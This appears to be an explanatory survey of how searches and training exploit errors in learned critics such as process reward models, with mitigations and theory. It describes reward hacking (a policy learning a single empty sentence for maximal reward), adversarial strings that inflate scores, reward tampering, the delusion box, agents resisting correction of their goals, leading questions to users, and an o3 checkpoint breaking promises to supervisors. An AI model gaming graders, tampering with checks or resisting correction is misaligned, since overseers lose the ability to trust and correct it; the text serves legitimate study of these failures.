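Search leaves the language model unchanged, so it can exploit the PRM's errors only on text that the model would write anyway. Training is a harsher test of a PRM because the model can change its writing until it produces something the PRM overrates. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM's score as the only reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

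The two PRMs failed in different ways. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the model wrote elaborate but faulty solutions, and the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. As a test of how much of the reward came from style, another language model reworded the solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model scored 0.25, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training.

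With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects errors would not penalize it, but its value as a complete answer is 0. The same sentence would do little harm as the first step in a beam search, because the search would continue from it, but a policy in training can learn to stop there.

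The Qwen PRM had looked more robust in an earlier test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise a PRM's scores when added to faulty solutions. For the smaller Skywork PRM, the best string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems. For a larger Skywork PRM, the best string raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.35. For the Qwen PRM, no string improved on the starting score of 0.66. The researchers suggest that scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step protects the Qwen PRM, because a string that raises one step's score lowers the scores of other steps. Scoring by the lowest step did not protect it against a policy that had learned to write no mathematics.

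The PRMs were also good at ignoring harmless changes. Rewording a solution from an existing benchmark changed the average score by 0.02 or less. Inserting a false assumption instead lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average and the larger Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Training completely defeated only the Qwen PRM, even though these results suggest it is better at detecting errors.

These results show which outputs the PRMs will reward, but not how often a search would find them. The untrained model was also too weak to solve many AIME problems, so a PRM had few correct solutions to reward. A stronger model might have learned some mathematics from the same PRMs before it found the shortcuts.

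### What developers report

In an influential 2024 paper, Snell and colleagues argued that extra computation when answering can improve a language model's performance more than extra parameters can. They found that guided search helped most on problems of moderate difficulty. Yu and colleagues also found larger gains from guided search at Levels 2 to 4 than at the easiest and hardest levels when each method produced one solution.

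The choice of critic can decide whether search helps at all. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* compared two scores in the same beam search, using 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including medicine and logic. One was the Math-Shepherd PRM's score, and the other was the language model's own confidence in its text. These are the changes in accuracy between no search and a beam of four:

| Language model | PRM score | Model's own confidence |
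|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Llama | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Mistral | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |

The declines in the last column are uncertain because the results for the wider beam have standard errors of about 3 points. The gains with the PRM are more consistent and show that guided search beats a single attempt, but the study didn't include best-of-N, which might have gained just as much.

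DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried both PRMs and tree search while building its reasoning model R1, but gave up on both for training. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives three reasons for dropping PRMs: general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps, correct step labels are hard to get in large numbers, and a model trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it. DeepSeek instead used automatic checks of the final answer as the reward for mathematics and code. The report also says that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can assist a guided search, but that these benefits were small compared with the extra computation PRMs required in large-scale training.

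For tree search, DeepSeek wanted to repeat AlphaZero's cycle, in which the search produces better training data and the training produces a better critic. Because there were so many possible continuations, DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each partial solution, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train the critic, which guided every step, well enough for the cycle to keep improving. *DeepSeek-R1* says tree search can still improve answers when it uses a critic trained beforehand. It presents these as DeepSeek's own failed attempts, and says they don't prove that the methods can't work.

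R1 can detect a mistake and try another approach within one long solution, so it performs some of the search without a separate critic. Sampling multiple answers still improves the results. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with single answers and 86.7% with a majority vote. At least one of 64 answers was right for 90% of the problems.

### Value-guided search for agents

*KARL* (2026) applies guided search to an agent that answers questions by looking things up in a large collection of documents. The developers ran the agent many times, marked each run as right or wrong, and trained a smaller language model to predict the mark from every point in the run. This critic is a value model in the strict sense, because its score at any point estimates the probability that this agent will go on to answer correctly. The training skips text returned by the search tool, since the agent didn't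 write it.

At each step, the agent writes two possible next actions, such as two different queries, and continues with the one that scores higher. The program repeats this process several times and combines the answers in a vote, weighting each answer by the value model's score for its run. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single unguided run to 70.4% with 17 guided runs.

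Much of that gain probably comes from combining many runs. A closely related version of the agent, which had no value model, improved from 58.5% to 69.5% by reading the answers from 20 of its own runs and writing a final one. The test had 230 questions, so the difference between 70.4% and 69.5% is about two questions. The value model did help, since the weighted vote beat a plain majority vote.

The weighted vote also beat best-of-N, which used the same scores but kept only the highest-scoring run. One would expect this if the value model sometimes greatly overrates a wrong run, because best-of-N would return that run's answer, while a weighted vote would do so only if the run's score exceeded the combined score of the runs that agree on another answer.

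KARL's agent can recover from a bad choice, because a useless query doesn't change the documents. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out that many agents take actions they can't reverse. It recommends that these agents search over pairs of states and actions, with a language model predicting each action's result. The search then depends on a learned model as well as a critic, and a plan can score highly because the predicted result is wrong, even if the critic would have scored the real result correctly.

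## Methods that limit the exploitation of value errors

Designers can reduce the harm from value errors by changing the critic's estimate, the amount of selection, how the search moves, or the final test a plan must pass. The maximin rule, the round-trip check and the penalty that keeps TD-M(PC)²'s policy prior near its planner are remedies for particular systems. The methods below apply more widely, but most need information that the critic's score doesn't contain.

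### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

A *pessimistic* planner ranks its options by

score − λ · uncertainty

where λ sets the size of the penalty. An ordinary critic outputs only the score, so the uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. A common source is an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained critics whose disagreement serves as the estimate.

In the corridor example, an agent at A chooses between B, which is worth 0.9, and the side passage D, which is worth 0. Suppose four critics score B at 0.92, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.94, and D at 0.80, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00. The averages are 0.93 for B and 0.95 for D, so an agent that uses the average enters D. The standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.09. With λ = 1, subtracting them from the averages gives 0.92 for B and 0.86 for D, so the agent goes to B. Ranking each option by its lowest score, another common rule, also favours B.

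A penalty that outweighs D's lead of 0.02 is enough to make the agent avoid D, even without any evidence that D is bad. The agent would also avoid D if D were actually a shortcut worth 1.00.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both rules with small reward models, again measuring quality with a gold model. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, quality did not decline under either rule, but it did under plain averaging when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the ensemble's score was used as the reward to train a language model, both rules reduced the decline in quality, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for departing from the original model.

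A planner can also estimate uncertainty with a single critic. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on a language model's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error serves as the uncertainty. They trained it only on grade-school problems from GSM8K, then used it in best-of-N on three sets of problems:

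| Problems | Reward model at its best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two sets, picking the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the reward model with the penalty, so the penalty was too weak where the reward model was least reliable. Some of the gain may come from recognising badly formatted answers. In the example Yu, Wu and Block analyse, the answer the reward model ranked first was wrong and lacked the required final line.

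A penalty on unusual answers can only catch errors that look unusual, and most of the adversarial plans Tian and colleagues found did not look unusual.

### Errors that several critics share

Suppose D looks so much like C that all four critics make the same mistake and score it at 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so D's pessimistic score is 0.94, which beats B's 0.92. The agent enters D, and the critics' agreement makes this look like a safe choice.

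Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble helps when its members' errors are correlated. If each of J critics has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If J critics have equal error variance and pairwise error correlation ρ, their average has the same error variance as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent critics. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of critics would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. A higher correlation also makes the critics disagree less, so close agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

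They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If an answer's true value were higher by some amount and every critic's error on it were lower by the same amount, its scores would be the same. No calculation on the scores can therefore distinguish a good answer from one that every critic overrates.

An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary. One noisy measure is not enough, because its noise cannot be distinguished from an error the critics share, so Afrin and Shihab use two measures whose errors are unrelated. On GSM8K they used exact marking and a separate reward model, but with 80 pairs of answers, their bound on the error was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

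In one test, a weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than a typical single model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems. Using the lowest score, penalising disagreement between the models, or weighting them by their correlations did not clearly improve on the plain average.

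Using more varied critics helps somewhat. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles shared errors that language models trained against them learned to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar result for a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators. Late in training, the score the ensemble gave kept rising while the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell, much as it did with a single evaluator.

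### Carrying uncertainty through a search tree

A tree search combines many scores, so a pessimistic version has to combine their uncertainties as well. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a method for programs like AlphaZero and MuZero. Each leaf receives a score and an estimated variance, and backup carries both towards the root. For a leaf k steps below an action, the variance shrinks by a factor of γ²ᵏ, and the program adds the discounted variance of any predicted rewards on the way. During selection, the program replaces Q(s,a) with

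Q(s,a) + β · (average standard deviation of the results for a)

and adds the usual exploration bonus.

The program averages the standard deviations because the same critic supplies every score. If ten visits each return a result with a standard deviation of 0.1, the action's standard deviation stays at 0.1. Treating the errors as independent would reduce it to about 0.03, and the search would understate its uncertainty.

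A negative β makes the search pessimistic. In the earlier example of actions A and B, A's leaves all score 0.6, while B has one leaf that scores 0.95 but is really worth 0.2. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the overrated leaf and 0.05 for the others. With β = −1, the overrated leaf counts as 0.45 and each of A's leaves as 0.55, so B can't overtake A however often the search returns to that leaf.

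Oren and colleagues propose using a negative β but tested only a positive one. A positive β makes the search favor uncertain branches, so the agent collects data there. Their version of AlphaZero needed far fewer attempts than the ordinary version to learn to write a short program in a one-instruction programming language. Exploration also lets the agent correct the critic's errors, which a pessimistic agent would leave in place because it avoids D. One reasonable arrangement is to explore during training, when mistakes do little harm, and switch to a negative β afterwards.

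Both versions depend on good estimates of uncertainty, and these are harder to obtain for MuZero's abstract internal states.

*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) applies a form of Thompson sampling to searches over text. Thompson sampling generally draws a random value for each candidate from the critic's range of plausible values and keeps the candidates with the highest draws, so an uncertain candidate is sometimes kept even if its average score is low. With 16 samples on GSM8K, the search produced at least one correct solution for 90.5% of the problems, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search.

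### Choosing how many options to compare

If quality rises and then falls as a search grows, the designer can leave the critic alone and stop near the peak. Let Q(u) again be the average true value of options at score rank u. Suppose Q(u) = u − u⁹⁹, which rises almost in line with rank, turns down within the top 5%, and reaches 0 at the very top. Best-of-N then has an expected true value of

N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 99)

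This is 0.49 for one option, 0.82 for ten, 0.49 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000.

Best-of-N can have more than one such turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can have at most one for any bounded true reward. For example, if options are worth 1 in the bottom 40% of ranks and between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and 0 everywhere else, the expected value is 0.41 at N = 1, 0.09 at 10, 0.94 at 500 and 0.14 at 20,000, so it turns twice. The claim does hold if Q itself has a single peak, which is plausible for a critic that is useful on ordinary options and misleading on extreme ones.

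Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of answers that have both a critic's score and a true reward. It converts the scores to ranks and looks for the n at which one more option would bring no gain:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In the example above, the solution is n ≈ 10.

HedgeTune can also tune two gentler forms of selection. *Soft best-of-n* picks each of n answers with a probability proportional to exp(b · score). At b = 0 the choice is random, and as b grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and samples that many answers, so with μ = 9 it compares ten on average. Its advantage over best-of-n is that μ can take any positive value, not only whole numbers. It also nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying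 near the model's ordinary answers. For the same average score, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from those answers is at most 0.007 above the minimum. If μ is too high, the true quality of the chosen answers still falls after its initial rise, as it does with best-of-n.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the critic's ranking within the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned b got 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also tested small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak when quality rose and then fell, but when the reward model conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was b = 0, which ignores the reward model.

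HedgeTune needs true rewards for its calibration sample, which many tasks lack. The turning point also depends on the highest ranks, which a small sample barely covers. A new type of prompt may need a new calibration.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) presents an algorithm that accepts or rejects sampled answers at random, so that extra samples can't push the selection too far from the model's ordinary output. The paper proves that the algorithm's performance does not degrade as N grows. But according to Yu, Wu and Block, the method is too cautious in practice and usually fails to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

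### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a rule that limits the harm from the critic's errors without requiring any knowledge of them. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of plans that the designer trusts, such as the plans a competent person might make. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 1% when q = 0.01.

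This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the trusted distribution) / q

If one in a million plans drawn from the trusted distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a disastrous plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This bound holds even if the critic scores the disastrous plans highest, and the designer doesn't need to know which plans are disastrous.

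Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since N samples from the trusted distribution are at most N times as likely as one sample to include a disaster. But for the same limit, the quantilizer reaches slightly higher scores, with an average rank of 0.995 at q = 0.01, compared with 0.990 for best-of-100.

The bound doesn't help when bad plans are common relative to q. In an earlier example, 1% of options shared a flaw that gave them a score of 6 and a true value of −2. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a flawed option one time in ten, and its choices are worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.79 for best-of-10. With q = 0.01, the bound still holds, but it allows the 1% risk of picking a flawed option to grow 100-fold, to certainty. The top 1% consists almost entirely of flawed options, and the average value falls to about −2.

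Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes each of ten actions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them. A language model's output distribution is easy to sample from but isn't necessarily safe.

### Sampling with random backtracking

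*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* introduces VGB, a method that can undo earlier steps, unlike beam search. VGB is designed to sample answers in proportion to the language model's probability times the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, VGB should sample only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the model would.

VGB takes a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. In each round, it stays where it is half the time, which ensures that the walk converges. Otherwise it either removes the last step or adds a new one. The weight for removing the last step is the critic's score of the current partial solution. The weight for each new step is the language model's probability of writing it times the critic's score of the result.

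If the critic's scores were exact, a partial solution's score would equal the average score of its continuations, and VGB would go back in half of its moves. If the critic instead scores the current partial solution at 0.8 and its continuations at 0.2 on average, VGB goes back 80% of the time, so later scores can correct an earlier overestimate.

A method that only moves forward can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is right if it contains no c. If the critic scores a partial answer 10% too high whenever it ends in a, forward sampling picks the letter a 52% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for answers of 100 letters, but about 0.98 for answers of 10,000 letters, which means the two distributions barely overlap.

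VGB's main guarantee requires exact rewards for finished answers and scores for partial answers that are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The finished answers then follow the correct distribution as closely as desired, even if ε never shrinks. For answers of H steps, the number of rounds grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, so scores that are wrong by up to a factor of two require 16 times as many rounds as exact scores. A run may also end on a partial answer, so VGB has to start again up to about H times, which brings the total to roughly H³.

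The paper's example against beam search, mentioned earlier, also shows the advantage of sampling. Answers are strings of 20 bits. Strings that start with 0 earn 1 if their last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Those that start with 1 always earn 1/512. Averaged over random continuations, an opening 1 is worth twice as much as an opening 0, so a beam of up to 512 strings soon contains only strings that start with 1. A sampler that chooses each bit in proportion to the same exact values opens with 0 a third of the time, and whenever it does, it earns 1. Ten attempts have a 98% chance of at least one such success. Every two bits added to the strings double the width that beam search needs, but the sampler's chance of success per attempt stays at a third.

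The condition on the scores is hard to meet. A critic trained on a language model's ordinary output may be accurate on that output on average, yet its scores may still be useless on the rare path to a right answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that when the finished answers have no exact reward either, no method can use such a critic to sample well unless the critic's average error is exponentially small.

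The experiments are also on small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for a short Python function. On the Python task, VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70, compared with 92 for forward sampling, and the two were about equal on the other measures. VGB usually used more computation.

### Ending the search in an exact check

The strongest protection is to accept a plan only after an exact check. In formal mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line and reject it if any step doesn't follow. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2024, searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, with a network that suggests proof steps and estimates how promising a position is. The search may waste time on a dead end that the network overrates, or fail to find a proof because the network underrates the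 right step, but neither error can make Lean accept a false proof.

An exact check also removes the turning point in best-of-N, because extra candidates can't make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. They still can if the check is only nearly exact. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a search that tries 10,000 bad answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

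At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lean doesn't check whether a translation is faithful, so a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Most tasks outside mathematics lack such a check, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of a good business plan or a helpful reply, and because many outcomes can be observed only after the agent has acted. A simulator can test a robot's plan in advance, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Software is an intermediate case. Tests give exact results but usually cover only some of the possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass them all.

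Designers can check some parts of a task exactly, such as whether a program compiles or a payment stays within a limit, and use the learned value function to score the rest. The search can then exploit the value function's errors only among plans that pass those checks.

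## Whether the search aims at the outcome, the forecast or the score

The methods above limit what a search can gain from errors the critic already makes. An agent could also get a high score by changing the critic or tampering with the exact check its plan must pass. Whether its planner would favour such a plan depends on what the planner computes.

### Three designs and one choice

A *present-critic agent* forecasts the outcome of each plan, scores each forecast with its current critic, and chooses the plan with the highest score. This is a score-selecting search, and nearly all the planners described so far work roughly this way.

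A *score-seeking agent* predicts what its critic will output later and chooses the plan that it expects to lead to the highest output. It treats the critic as part of the world that its plans can affect.

An *outcome-seeking agent* values what actually happens and treats the score as fallible evidence about it. It chooses the plan with the highest expected true value, given the score and any other evidence it has.

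Suppose all three agents have the same critic and the same three plans:

| Plan | True value | Present critic's score | Critic's later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, which works | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| F, which the critic overrates | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| T, which alters the critic | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The present-critic agent takes F, and the score-seeking agent takes T.

The outcome-seeking agent's choice depends on how far it trusts each score. Suppose it expects a typical plan to be worth 5, with a variance of 4. W is a familiar kind of plan, so its score of 8 has an error variance of 1. Shrinking that score towards 5, as Smith and Winkler recommend, gives 7.4. If F is unfamiliar and its score of 9 has an error variance of 12, that score shrinks to 6.0 and the agent takes W. But if the agent thinks F's score is as reliable as W's, F's score shrinks only to 8.2, and the agent takes F, making the same mistake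 as the present-critic agent. The later reading of 10 doesn't help T, because T would produce that reading however badly things went.

Exploiting a value error therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent wants high scores. An agent that cares only about the outcome will take F if it has no reason to doubt the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *gaming*, in which an agent collects reward that the designers assigned by mistake, as in F, from *tampering*, in which it interferes with the process that produces the reward, as in T.

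Taking T is better evidence of score-seeking, but it isn't conclusive either. If the present critic wrongly scored T's consequences at 9.5, the present-critic agent would take T too. It is more informative to change one part of the situation and see whether the choice changes:

| Situation | Present-critic | Score-seeking | Outcome-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is unavailable | F | F, or W if the critic will notice its mistake | W, or F if it trusts the score |
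| The agent learns that F's score is wrong, but the critic stays the same | F | T | W |
| Designers correct the critic's score for F | W | T | W |

In the second row, the present-critic agent takes F even though it has been told about the error, because what it knows can affect the score only through the critic.

The agents also differ in whether they would check a forecast before acting on it. Suppose the outcome-seeking agent assigns W a value of 8 with certainty, and F a value of 9 with probability 0.6 and 2 otherwise. A test would reveal F's value but reduce the final value by 0.5. Testing first and then taking the better plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.5 = 8.1, which is more than the 8 from choosing W untested, so the agent runs the test. The present-critic agent already scores F at 9, and testing would only lower that to 8.5, so it chooses F without testing.

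### Fixed goals and the delusion box

The distinction is older than these planners. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects that a reinforcement learning agent aims to maximize its expected rewards, which is not what people want from it. Dewey proposed an *observation-utility* agent instead. Its designers give it a utility function over its whole history of observations and actions, and it applies that function to the futures it forecasts. Abram Demski's essay "Stable Pointers to Value" (2017) describes the same step for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent should evaluate possible futures with its current utility function instead of predicting what the function will output later.

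A fixed utility function can still receive false inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with a hypothetical program called the *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent writes the program, so it can replace any observation with one it prefers.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

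P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent more closely matches the present-critic design. Its goal is a fixed pattern of observations, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. Suppose the real task takes ten steps, but the box can display the right pattern in three. The agent will use the box if it thinks the probability of having one is more than 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. It does this without changing its goal or seeking rewards.

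The image-matching planners that Tian and colleagues tested have a similar weakness in principle, because holding a photograph of the goal in front of the camera would count as success.

Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one avoids constant use of the box, because the box would hide the world it is trying to learn about. They also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because only its original program keeps the box set to maximum reward. These are informal arguments about idealized agents with unlimited computation, so they show what an objective favours, not what a trained network will do.

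Bill Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A good model predicts that putting a photograph in front of the camera does not move the real object. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the remedy depends on the model's accuracy. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can get a high reward by reaching those beliefs, without tampering with anything, as in plan F.

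### Planning with the present reward function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent would change its own goal. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three ways of valuing that command:

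| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either present or future | Favours it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will actually have | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent seeks the score, so its optimal action is to type the command that sets its utility to a constant 1. With γ = 0.99, it then expects a total utility of 100, the maximum possible. The ignorant agent doesn't account for how a change would affect its later moves, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would play bad chess if its utility were constant, and it judges that future by its current utility function, which rewards winning.

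The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's first policy is exactly optimal, that the agent knows which actions would modify it, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on its modifications. Under these assumptions, every policy it switches to will keep choosing optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that an optimal agent won't modify itself if it requires a strict gain before doing so.

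A planner with a learned critic is far from exactly optimal. It could change itself by mistake if the critic overrated the result, as in the case where T scored 9.5. The theorem also covers only the utility function, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Their realistic agent has an awkward side effect. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later showed that planning with the present reward function doesn't have to have this effect. A standard reinforcement learning agent adds up the rewards it will receive, each from the reward function in force at the time. Their alternative, *current-reward-function optimization*, applies the function in force now, at time k, to every future state:

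Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) becomes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state at time t, and Θₜ holds the settings of the reward function at that time.

A small grid with rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent passes by, and the agent can change it by stepping on certain tiles.

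| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the rewards it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores future changes | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The agent in the last row plans as though it will always have its present reward function, so it has no incentive to protect or alter that function. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The agent that plans for changes is claimed to have only one possible motive for influencing its reward function, which is to preserve it. That claim also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing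 about how the world will develop. These assumptions can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from this work that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has a formally derived incentive to modify the enforcement process. The argument fits score-seeking agents and agents that plan for changes to their goals, but it is too strong for agents in general. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues derive their claims from causal diagrams, which they say can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Their agent that ignores future changes is also a counterexample, provided the assumptions hold.

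### Treating the score as evidence

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe the outcome-seeking design, which they call *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximize the reward function its user intends. It never observes that function, and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. In the grid, if the agent knows the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. Under assumptions like those above, its only motive for influencing the user's feedback is to make the feedback more informative. That motive may still be dangerous, since the agent could also get information by interrogating the user forcefully.

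The agent's judgement depends on its assumptions about how the evidence arises. Nobody observes the intended reward, so the agent can't learn from experience how reliable its evidence is, and the designers have to specify that reliability. The error variance of 12 that led the outcome-seeking agent to reject F is one such assumption. If the designers had set it to 1, the agent would have taken F.

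Learning a goal can also give an agent a reason to influence what it learns. *Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's proposal for an agent that is unsure of its utility function and judges each possible future by what it would believe about utility in that future. For example, such an agent might be able to deliver either three diamonds or ten rocks without knowing which its owner wants. If it takes answers at face value, it does best by asking a leading question that gets the answer "rocks". An agent with an accurate model of its owner would give that answer little weight, since the owner would say "rocks" to that question whichever they wanted. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agents and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

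### MuZero and the tampering it has already experienced

MuZero's search fits the present-critic design. Training does not require MuZero's internal states to represent the critic as something a move could alter, and the search plans as though the present network will never change. Like the agent that ignores changes to its reward function, MuZero therefore has no incentive to protect its critic or interfere with it.

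Training complicates this because, once the agent has carried out an overrated plan such as F, the real rewards lower that plan's score and the agent switches to W, as in the corridor example.

The same training can teach the agent to tamper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. Suppose that, while exploring, the agent finds by chance a sequence of moves, T, that rewrites the game's score and earns a reward of 10. If each round of training moves the critic's score for T halfway to that reward, the critic's score rises from 1 to 5.5, 7.8, 8.9 and 9.4 over four rounds. The search then ranks T above even an uncorrected F. It still scores forecasts with its present critic, but that critic now gives tampering a high score. Planning with the present critic therefore protects best against tampering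 that has never produced a reward in training.

### Language models that know about their graders

A language model's training text includes descriptions of how developers train and grade language models, so the model can represent its grader and reason about it. A search guided by a PRM can therefore combine two designs. The search program is an ordinary score-selecting search, while the language model that proposes the steps may be writing whatever it predicts the PRM will score highly. But a model can also exploit a PRM without representing it. The small model that Tiwari and colleagues trained to write a single contentless sentence needn't have had any information about its PRM.

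In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of knowledge and its effects. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a program that reliably earns high rewards isn't reward-seeking unless it has such beliefs.

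Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

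They applied this to two checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

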